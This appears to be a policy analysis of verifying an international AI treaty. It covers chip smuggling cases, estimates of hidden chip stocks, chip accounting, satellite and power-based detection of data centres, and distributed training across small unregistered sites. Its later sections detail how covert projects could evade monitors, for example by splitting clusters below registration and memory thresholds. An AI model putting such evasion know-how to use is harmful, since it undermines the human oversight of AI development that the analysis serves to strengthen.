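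Other cases show how easily smugglers change routes and disguises. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions at the start of December 2026. Those prosecutions had produced some guilty pleas and judgments, and one ruling that excluded key evidence. In one case the alleged buyer was an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. In another, prosecutors allege that a Houston warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes separate charges against defendants who allegedly sought chips for China by way of Thailand. Federal authorities have arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million in servers (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers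 To China*). In Taiwan, prosecutors have charged nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

Some chips reached Chinese owners without leaving the United States. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned firms based in the US had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia (ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026)). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that diversion was hard for his company to control because the leak was likely at a "customer's customer's customer". He has an interest in saying so, but his account fits the other cases. Sellers usually know only the first buyer, and the smuggling happens after that sale.

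### Rules that keep changing

The volume of smuggling depends on what buyers can get legally as well as on enforcement. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between then and July, when the US government lifted the restriction.

BIS loosened the controls further in January 2026, when it began to consider individual applications to sell China the H200, a faster relative of the H100. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million exports. If smuggling fell in 2026, this might therefore reflect weaker demand for smuggled chips rather than better enforcement.

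Washington then tightened its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. India, through which C4ADS traced some shipments, is not among the five. The rule also requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Such rental had generally been legal and gave Chinese developers an alternative to smuggling, so restricting it could push some of them back to smugglers.

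Countries that tolerate evasion may also face penalties under the rule. American officials had already tried persuading Malaysia in March 2025, when they asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and its trade minister announced a task force to tighten regulations (Fortune (2025)). Twenty months later, Malaysia was on the list of countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion.

### Would a treaty do better?

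The timing of these cases is discouraging. Prosecutors date the Supermicro scheme from about October 2023 and announced charges in March 2026. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before the charges, so officials knew more than the public did. Even so, a large hidden cluster could pass the MIRI draft's training ceiling within days. Treaty members can learn from a two-year investigation which chips are missing, and perhaps who took them, but it will come too late to stop the first training run.

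The total of 660,000 H100e is a poor guide to what one covert project could collect, because the chips went to many buyers. A dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. But the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases each involve more than 100,000 H100e, as much capacity as the hypothetical secret project that worried participants in the Plan A discussion. A buyer with a government's money might have been able to buy all the chips from one of these schemes.

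The biggest reason to expect a treaty to hold better than the export controls is that China would help enforce it. The export controls are one-sided, and selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise and buyers have no reason under Chinese law to hide what they bought. If China had joined an agreement, its police and inspectors would be looking for the chips. An owner would have to hide the building, the electricity supply and the staff for as long as the project lasted. China would also have to register the chips that smugglers had already delivered, although some would surely stay unregistered.

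The United States has also spent little on enforcement. According to CNAS, the annual BIS budget for export enforcement is about $55 million, while smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. Governments that believed superintelligence might kill everyone could easily afford a hundred times as much. CNAS also recommends software that lets owners prove that a chip is not in China, which would be much harder to fake than a sticker. A treaty could require this software on every new chip.

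These advantages mostly concern private smugglers and would do little against a member government that hid its own chips. Smuggled chips already sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, and a treaty that made them scarcer would probably raise the reward for smuggling. It would also make dealers hide their business. Half of Epoch AI's method depends on people who openly sell chips and talk to reporters, so a treaty might greatly reduce smuggling while leaving monitors less certain how much remained.

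Countries outside the agreement would be in China's current position. Reselling chips there would be legal unless their own governments banned it, and smugglers could supply buyers using the same front companies, false labels and transit ports. Members could restrict sales to countries that seemed likely to pass chips on, but they would have to identify those countries first, and the United States was still adding to its list of them four years after its first controls.

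## How many AI chips could stay hidden under an agreement?

Members of an agreement would try to count every AI chip on their territory. The hidden stock is the chips that monitors do not know about or cannot locate. No government has attempted such a count, so the two published estimates of the hidden stock rest largely on judgement.

### Two estimates

MIRI's post on covert projects guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would stay hidden, but says "Nobody knows" the real number. Its author is optimistic that monitors could find the vast majority of existing chips, and effectively all new ones once they were watching the factories. The post gives no calculation for the guess, which also assumes a lot of political will. The author expects that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept invasive inspections, and would spend billions of dollars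 on better ones if the first did not work.

*Covert AI Projects*, the AI Futures Project's supplement to Plan A, also covers the case of a Chinese government that begins diverting chips a year before the deal, with both China and the United States carrying out their plans competently. The team estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The team's members had different intuitions while writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

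The interval estimates how much China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence, but American officials might suspect something much earlier. It also covers only China, though the United States has about six times China's computing capacity, on RAND's figures, and could run a diversion of its own. MIRI's guess is broader because it covers any chips that monitors miss in the member states, including those that a company hides from its own government.

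### Reconciling the Plan A figures

Discussions of Plan A cite three other numbers that seem to conflict: a median of 1.5 million H100e, a covert project with 500,000, and a promise to track down 98.5 percent of all chips. They are easier to compare as shares of the world's stock, which a member of the AI Futures Project put at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, the year of the deal in the scenario. By that estimate, the supplement's interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

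One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project, to which the team assigned about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 percent of the world's stock. This figure is inside the interval but towards the lower end.

The 1.5 million figure is the supplement's median, according to a reader who questioned the team about it. A team member replied that the number was "before accounting for detection", so it describes how many chips a diversion effort might collect and leaves out the chance that somebody later finds the project. This may be why the project in the story is smaller, since a project that stays hidden for years is more likely to be small.

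The median is still a little odd. On a stock of 200 million, 1.5 million is 0.75 percent, exactly halfway between 0.1 and 1.4 percent. When an estimate spans such a wide range, the median is usually nearer the low end. The geometric mean of the two ends, for example, is about 0.37 percent, or roughly 750,000 H100e. The team may have applied its percentages to a larger stock. The scenario's deal takes full effect only in early 2030, when the world might have more than 400 million H100e, and 0.37 percent of 400 million is about 1.5 million. If so, both ends of the range in chips should be about twice as high.

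The 98.5 percent figure comes from Astral Codex Ten, which applies it in one place to all existing chips and in another to China's. The undetected 1.5 percent would be 3 million H100e if it referred to the world's chips, but only 360,000 if it referred to China's alone and China still had the 12 percent of world capacity that RAND gave it in 2025. The supplement measures shares of the world's compute, so 3 million is probably the right reading. That is slightly above the top of the interval, which suggests that 98.5 percent is a cautious lower limit on what monitors would find. The post also says at one point that the United States could be confident of "at least" 98.5 percent.

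### Both estimates on one scale

MIRI's guess is an absolute number, while the AI Futures Project's estimate is a share of the world's compute. A share makes more sense for Plan A, where a covert project would compete with legal developers whose stock keeps growing. Comparing the two requires knowing the size of the world's stock when MIRI made its guess. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e, was about 3 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which implies a total of roughly 22 million H100e.

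As a share of that total, MIRI's range is about 0.05 to 2.3 percent, which contains the AI Futures Project's range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent. The absolute estimates are much further apart, with upper ends of 500,000 H100e for MIRI and 2.8 million for the AI Futures Project, but nearly all of that gap comes from the different dates they apply to. A Chinese effort that obtained 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 would have had 22,000 to 310,000 H100e, which is within MIRI's range. The two groups therefore roughly agree on how good the monitoring would be, though neither has measured it.

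MIRI's upper limit may be too low even for 2025, because Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling into China exceeds it by 160,000 H100e. Even if no other chips were hidden anywhere, about a quarter of those smuggled chips would have to be registered for MIRI's guess to hold.

The unit also does not capture some differences between chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Epoch converts chips into H100e by comparing their theoretical 8-bit speeds. A chip that runs no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit format counts for half as much on this scale as it would on a scale based on 16-bit speed. Neither scale accounts for memory, so two hidden stocks with the same H100e could differ considerably in what they can do.

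### Why delay adds chips

The world's stock is growing so fast that the date of signing matters about as much as the quality of the monitoring. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, made for the group's earlier scenario, projected that the stock would grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. One year of growth at that rate gives 22.5 million, close to the total that Epoch AI's figures imply for the end of 2025. The table below applies the same hidden share to successive signing dates. Its figure for the end of 2026 is 22 million multiplied by 2.25.

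| Signing date | World stock (H100e) | 0.1% hidden | 1.4% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 22 million | 22,000 | 310,000 |
| End of 2026 | 50 million | 50,000 | 700,000 |
| End of 2027 | 100 million | 100,000 | 1.4 million |
| Start of 2029 | 200 million | 200,000 | 2.8 million |

Monitors who missed 0.9 percent of AI chips at the end of 2025 would have missed about 200,000 H100-equivalents. By the start of 2029, missing only 0.1 percent would leave the same amount hidden, so monitors would have to cut the share they miss to a ninth just to keep the hidden stock from growing.

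Fast growth also helps anyone who starts diverting chips shortly before a deal. If the stock grows 2.25 times in a year, 56 percent of the capacity at the end of the year is less than a year old. A government that began a year before signing could therefore intercept chips from more than half of the eventual stock before they reached customers, which is probably easier than removing them from a working data centre. The effort would still be large for China. If China had 12 percent of the world's 200 million H100e, the top of the Plan A interval would be nearly 12 percent of its capacity and about a fifth of what it had acquired in the past year. The bottom would be less than 1 percent of its capacity.

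Some of the growth comes from faster chips, so a hidden stock of a given capacity also takes up less space each year. The newest smuggled chips each provide 2.5 H100e, so 200,000 of them would provide 500,000 H100e.

The share of chips that stays hidden could fall if most new chips go into giant data centres, whose owners would struggle to hide many of them. It could rise as more countries learn to make chips and as governments get more warning that a deal is coming. There is no good evidence about which effect would be stronger. But the share would have to fall by more than half every year to offset the growth in the total stock of chips, and it is hard to see why it would.

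### How monitors would count

Chip accounting works much like a shop's stock check. Monitors add up the chips that a country has made or imported, subtract those it no longer has, and compare the result with what they can find:

*missing chips = made + imported − exported − certified destroyed − counted at declared sites*

Suppose a country's records show that it made or imported 5 million chips, exported 200,000 and destroyed 100,000. Inspectors should then find 4.7 million. If they find 4.65 million, 50,000 are unaccounted for. The count alone can't show whether those chips are in a secret cluster or the records are wrong. A clerical error could explain the gap, since 50,000 is only 1 percent of the 5 million chips in the records.

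The United Nations paper on verification lists the amount of compute, and its rough or precise location, among the things inspectors can check now or in the near future. But checking a total to within 0.1 percent is much harder than checking it to within a few percent. One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post quoted Plan A as promising 99.99 percent confidence that 99.9 percent of compute had passed verification. Even if monitors achieved this for every chip in the world, the remaining 0.1 percent of a stock of 200 million H100e would be 200,000 H100e.

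Monitors can reduce the error by comparing different companies' records. A chip leaves records with its designer, the factory that made it, the supplier of its memory, the server maker, the shipping company and the buyer. A government that wanted to hide the chip would have to alter all of those records or invent a believable buyer, which is harder when the records are abroad. American officials can read Nvidia's sales records without China's help, but for Huawei's chips they would depend on Chinese companies' records. As China makes more of its own chips, monitors will be able to check less of its stock from outside the country.

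### Chips set aside before signing

The simplest way to build a hidden stock of chips is to buy them before anyone starts counting. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes two cases in which Huawei did something similar in response to export controls. In one, it used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. In the other, news of planned American controls on high-bandwidth memory leaked almost six months before they took effect in December 2024, and Huawei bought a year's supply.

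Treaty negotiations would probably give at least as much warning. They could easily last more than a year, and the participating governments would know about them from the start. The Plan A supplement assumes that China begins a year ahead, which may be too short for a government that suspected early where the talks were heading. Monitors could limit the damage by securing suppliers' records before the talks became public, so that they could later trace the chips buyers acquired in the meantime.

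A register that listed only finished chips would also miss stockpiles of parts. If each finished chip needed two dies and reached half the speed of an H100, two million dies would be enough for 500,000 H100e, MIRI's upper estimate. The owner would still need memory and a packaging plant to join it to the dies. Monitors would therefore have to count dies and memory as well as chips, including parts already in warehouses when the agreement began.

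### Chips lost in bad records

Some chips would go missing without anyone intending to hide them. Owners resell them, companies go bankrupt, and a broken server may sit in a storeroom for years. *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, explains that companies used to track sensitive chips by having employees watch a production run, follow the shipment to its destination and account for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse, and it is hard to do for millions of chips. Newer methods can show where a chip is and restrict where it works. They would greatly improve records for new chips, but they help less with older chips that lack the necessary features.

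Chips missing because of bad records are dangerous mostly if a broker gathers them up, or if a government blames the bad records for a gap it created on purpose. A thousand companies that each forgot about a hundred chips would add 100,000 to the hidden stock, but none of them could do much with its own share. Participants in the discussion of the launch post suggested buying chips back from their owners. This would probably bring in many forgotten or idle chips and make a deliberate gap easier to see, but it would do little to tempt a government that wanted chips more than money.

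### Secret production

Checking old sales would not reveal a chip that was never recorded, so monitors also need to watch the factories. MIRI suggests video cameras and spot checks in which inspectors count components at different stages of production and confirm that the factory disposes of defective parts.

Every chip factory produces many defective dies, and a country could hide working dies by reporting them as defective. Suppose a plant produces 600,000 dies in a year and 80 percent of them work. If the managers tell inspectors that only 75 percent work, they can remove 30,000 good dies as scrap. Inspectors could guard against this by testing a random sample of the rejects or watching workers destroy them. They could also compare the plant's figures with those of the memory makers. The diverted dies need high-bandwidth memory, and none would be available if every new stack went into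 a declared chip. This check would not catch dies paired with memory stockpiled before the agreement, and Huawei has stockpiled such memory.

Building a secret chip factory would be much harder than falsifying a scrap report. Chip production takes thousands of steps and depends on machines from very few suppliers. According to a Reuters report cited in the launch-post discussion, former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in Shenzhen by 2025. It had not yet made a working chip, and the Chinese government's target for that was 2028. A group working in secret under an agreement would probably need longer than this state-backed team, which could hire former ASML staff. Extra output from a factory that inspectors already visit is a more realistic worry, at least for the first few years.

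### Converted gaming hardware

Graphics cards for video games can also run AI models, and people own far too many for monitors to register them all. In its post, MIRI mentions that a covert project could buy them in bulk and modify them, but thinks this would be very easy to detect. For example, if a gaming card did a sixth of the work of an H100, a project would need 600,000 cards to reach 100,000 H100e. It would have to buy them without causing a noticeable shortage, employ people to modify them, and find room and electricity for far more machines than if it used proper AI chips. The cards also have less memory and slower connections, so the project would probably get less useful work from them than from 100,000 H100s. A few thousand cards would attract much less attention but add only several hundred H100e.

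## Could a hidden data centre, or a network of small sites, be found?

Hidden chips do no harm until they are running, and running chips draw electricity, give off heat and need staff. Monitors could search for all of these signs, and their chances of finding a site depend mostly on how many chips it holds.

### Electricity

An H100 draws about 700 watts, and the other processors, network switches and equipment around it can double that. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a lower figure per chip, 10 MW for 10,000 H100e. These figures imply 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100e. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with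 a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

| Hidden site | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10–15 MW | less than a fifth or so of an average cryptocurrency mine |
| 100,000 H100e | 100–150 MW | one to two average cryptocurrency mines |
| 500,000 H100e | 500–750 MW | the largest cryptocurrency mines, or a large aluminium smelter |

Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that makes 300,000 tonnes a year draws about 480 MW continuously. Even the biggest site in the table uses no more power than some ordinary industrial plants, though few places in any country use that much.

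Newer chips do more work per watt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the improvement at about 1.6 times a year. After three years at that rate, the latest chips would need only 24 to 37 MW to provide 100,000 H100e. A covert project would benefit only if it could still get new chips, so the improvement matters most for chips that a government diverts just before an agreement begins.

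A data centre running a long training job uses about the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Monitors could search electricity records for this pattern, but the search would also turn up cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that run continuously. A government running its own covert project could also withhold or falsify the records, or supply the site from its own generators. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens or low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think it would be difficult but feasible for a state to set up hundreds of megawatts in secret.

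### What satellites can see

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and its cooling equipment is usually its most distinctive feature from above. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that this equipment becomes less distinctive as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large chillers or a row of cooling towers. A row of towers looks odd beside a small building, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 H100e fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

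The best test of this reasoning used a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that satellites can find sites down to roughly 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide them. They acknowledge that this threshold is based on one analysis.

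A program that detects most known data centres may also raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand in a country with a million large buildings, analysts would have to rule out a thousand false alarms before they could be confident about a real site.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, gives more reason for doubt, warning that even a very large data centre may look too generic for analysts to find unless they already know where it is. Images are much better for following construction at a known site. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations. The study also describes aerial photographs of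 xAI's Colossus site in Memphis that showed 35 gas turbines, when the company had been offered permits for 15.

Estimates of what a building contains are rougher. Epoch AI estimated a capacity of 200 to 500 MW from the cooling equipment at Colossus, while the published figure was 300 MW. The researchers told TechSpot that such estimates can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed, which a photograph does not show.

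Public searches also depend heavily on documents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's team combines images with building permits and other local legal documents, which a secretive government would not publish. Even with these documents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular buildings, although it could trace 78 percent to an owner. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a treaty's monitors should be able to locate many more chips. Still, the two figures show that it is much easier to learn who owns a chip than where it is.

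The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and a new site of that size would appear in many images during construction. A government could avoid most of this exposure by putting chips in an existing building, or by finishing the work before monitors start looking. A site that would have been among the world's largest in mid-2024 might also pass for a routine one now. The leading data centres had about 100,000 H100e each at that time, while xAI's Colossus 2 will have 1.4 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

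Thermal images could show whether a suspicious building is in use. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one of a huge bitcoin mine in Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres, that shows activity in its cooling systems and substations. But a bitcoin mine and an AI cluster both turn electricity into heat, so an image like this can't be used to tell them apart. It would be more useful for checking that a data centre was off after its owner had promised to shut it down.

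Governments might also try unusual locations. Teague and colleagues examined whether a government could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They conclude that monitors would struggle to detect such a site once it was running, because the sea disperses the heat and the transformers' hum resembles that of ships and wind farms. But its construction would be conspicuous, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and monitors can track them. Repairs would also be extremely difficult. They therefore think a government would be more likely to use an underground site or disguise one as an ordinary industrial building. Monitors might detect these sites more easily once they were running, but would be less likely to notice their construction.

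### Staff, spies and inspectors

Repairs are also a problem on land. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have about 48 a day. Software can handle some of these, but technicians have to replace faulty parts. These technicians would know about the site, as would the builders, electricians and researchers.

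Suppose that 300 people know about a project and each has a 1 in 500 chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

*1 − 0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 45 percent*

With 3,000 people, the chance that at least one would talk would be more than 99 percent. But their decisions would not really be independent, because a government could make all of them less likely to talk by choosing loyal staff, watching them closely and threatening their families.

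Scher and colleagues hope that some would report the project anyway because they feared superintelligence themselves. Member states could also pay informants, though according to the draft's notes, other governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their countries. Cash rewards would probably work better against a company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty, and in 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would create similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends a similar programme for forbidden training runs.

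Intelligence agencies could search for hidden projects without waiting for someone to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that they first identify the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden work, then use informants and intercepted communications to learn more. They could also run stings in which agents offer jobs on a fake covert project or try to rent chips for one. These methods resemble past searches for secret weapons programmes, but AI research leaves less evidence because much of it needs few chips.

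An inspection could settle the question if inspectors knew which building to visit. Rahman cites the precedent of American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities, at 18 a year. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. At 18 a year, visiting them all would take between 19 and 74 years, not counting the factories and mines that might conceal another. Inspectors could go much faster with a larger staff, but they would still need images, records or informants to know where to start.

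### How the main verification studies judge the search

The most detailed study of how to verify an AI agreement treats satellite images as a supplement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, propose six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that tap the network links between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
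- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

These layers are meant partly to establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. For hidden sites, this is more plausible for the layers that rely on people, because nobody can attach a sensor to a chip they have not found. The devices would help mainly by making it harder to remove known chips unnoticed. The human layers are also closest to being ready, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well those layers would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

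Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report. One is that developers will be able to train a model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement must cover small sites as well as large ones. They think satellites and spies can reveal the broad outline of another country's AI programme, such as its investment in computing and power, but little about what its computers are doing. They judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious work. Most of that work concerns methods that need the other country's cooperation, which a government hiding a site would withhold at that site.

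Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. They doubt that monitors could reliably find every site that mattered, because a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They also point out that more than 80 percent of data-centre power goes to uses other than AI, so a search for data centres would lead inspectors to many irrelevant buildings, some housing classified government networks. The agreement limits chips, and fewer than 20 factories are essential to making them.

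This is a good argument for tracking chips first, but the chips in a hidden site are by definition ones that the tracking missed. The only remedy then is to find the building or someone who knows about it. Scher and Thiergart accept that monitors should both track chips and search for hidden sites.

Combining methods could help a good deal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If satellites had a 40 percent chance of finding a particular site, informants 30 percent and financial records 20 percent, and these chances were independent, there would be a 66 percent chance that at least one method would succeed (1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). The true figure would be lower, because a hostile government would try to defeat several methods at once, for example by putting the site inside a military base, where it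 could explain the guards, the power supply and the secrecy.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Nobody has published a better estimate, but intelligence agencies may be able to find more than outside researchers realise. On the public evidence, a capable state could probably hide 10,000 H100e in one place for some time, but would run a serious risk of being caught if it tried to hide 500,000.

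### Training across many sites

A project could reduce that risk by spreading its chips out. Developers normally prefer to keep them together, because after every step of training the chips share results over links that carry 400 gigabits a second or more. Ordinary internet connections are thousands of times slower.

Distributed training gets around this by exchanging results less often. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it on different data for a number of steps. The sites then send each other compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, and average the changes before continuing. Doing this every 50 steps instead of every step cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of 50, and compression can shrink each one by a factor of about 150. Rahman finds that connections of 100 megabits a second or less, slower than the average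 American home's download speed, could then be enough.

The largest published experiment of this type is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, or weights, that its developers trained over the internet in 2026. Rahman reports that it roughly matched Llama 2 70B, a Meta model of similar size, despite learning from much less text. The chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, so slow connections caused little delay. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half of what the MIRI draft allows anyone to use. Also in 2026, Google researchers published Decoupled DiLoCo, a version of the method that can mix different types of chip and keep going when some fail.

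A hidden network could consist of medium-sized sites or very small ones, which would pose different problems for monitors. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. Each would need about 6 MW, too little for Clymer's program to recognise it as a data centre. They guess that such a network might cost 30 percent more than a single site, which a determined state could easily afford. Each site would break the MIRI draft's registration rule, so finding one would prove a violation.

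A site with 16 H100e or less would be legal and unregistered. It would use roughly 20 kilowatts, and its owner could deny any connection with other sites. A project would need 6,250 such sites to assemble 100,000 H100e.

More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If monitors had a 5 percent chance of finding each of 20 sites in a year, and these chances were independent, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. With 6,250 sites, a 0.1 percent chance for each would make finding at least one nearly certain. Whether that would lead them to the rest depends on what records or staff they found there.

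### The gap in the MIRI draft

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what a network of unregistered sites could achieve. It covers runs of up to two years on sites no faster than 16 H100e each, connected by ordinary internet links. The table below lists the cheapest networks it found under the draft's original definition of a cluster.

| Compute reached (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent compute in one efficient cluster |
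|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first column already allows for the work lost by splitting up the training. The last also allows for choosing a model of the wrong size:

*equivalent compute = operations performed × η × χ*

η (eta) is the share of the work that remains useful after it is split up. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned, with greater losses when there are more copies. The other factor, χ (chi), is below 1 because a small site has room only for a small model, and training a small model for longer brings less and less improvement. For the network of 34 sites, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.63, so every 100 operations achieve about as much as 23 would in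 a single well-planned cluster.

The results are a problem for the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, because two small sites could exceed it for less than $2 million. Going from 34 sites to 4,706 multiplies the cost by more than 120 but the equivalent compute by only about three. Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as the current frontier without exceeding any proposed monitoring threshold, but that seems too strong for networks of sites this small. The simulator's estimate for the $3.8 billion network is about equal to the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Better training methods would make the new model much stronger than GPT-4, but they would do the same for anyone using a normal cluster.

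The two-year limit comes from a calculation of when a long run stops being worthwhile. If chips, methods and budgets are all improving quickly, a developer who waits can overtake one who has already started. The longest sensible run is:

*T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)*

The longest training run worth doing depends on how fast hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending grow each year. At today's rates it is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the MIRI draft hardware efficiency would grow by 6 percent a year, software efficiency by 50 percent and spending by 3 percent, which gives 740 days. An agreement would therefore make long, slow training runs more useful to someone breaking it, because everyone else would progress more slowly, but such a project would also have to avoid discovery for longer. Rahman notes that even six-month runs would be well above the legal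 thresholds.

These results rely heavily on extrapolation. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters. Some of the networks it simulates train models more than ten times larger, with up to 250 times as many copies. It also assumes that the project has all the training data it needs and that no site falls behind. Rahman considers most of the other assumptions pessimistic about what distributed training can do, and Covenant-72B did better than several of them. The finding that a network could pass 10²⁴ FLOP looks secure, since Covenant-72B came within about a factor of two of that amount. The figures for thousands of sites are much less certain.

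The simulator also showed that the draft's lack of a memory limit would help these networks. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay within 16 H100e and have about 4,000 gigabytes, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s. The extra memory makes room for a larger model, which wastes less of the training. The networks were already illegal, but monitors would have trouble proving that a small site belonged to one.

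MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) announced a change to the draft that would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. According to the post, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's full report, published in May, also gives about five times as many sites, but puts the cost increase at roughly 50 percent for a model of 10²⁵ FLOP. On the report's figures, the 34 sites would become about 170 and the cost would rise from $31 million to about $46 million.

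A sponsor who could afford $31 million could probably afford $46 million. The extra sites would be a bigger obstacle, since each one needs premises, deliveries and visits from technicians. The change would have little effect on other people, because ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers remain well below the limit. But it would not stop the cheapest violation in the table, two sites with 16 H100s each, because they would have exactly the amount of memory that the new rule allows.

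### Finding a network

Rahman rates how well various measures would work against distributed training by private groups and by states.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
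| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

No measure gets a high rating against states. The April post was more confident, calling it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret once all the methods were in place, on the grounds that it would need tens of thousands of sites and its organisers could not trust every technician. The networks in the full report are much smaller, and 170 sites might need only a few dozen technicians. A state could probably find that many people it trusted, but a company or criminal group would find it harder, especially if informers could expect a large reward.

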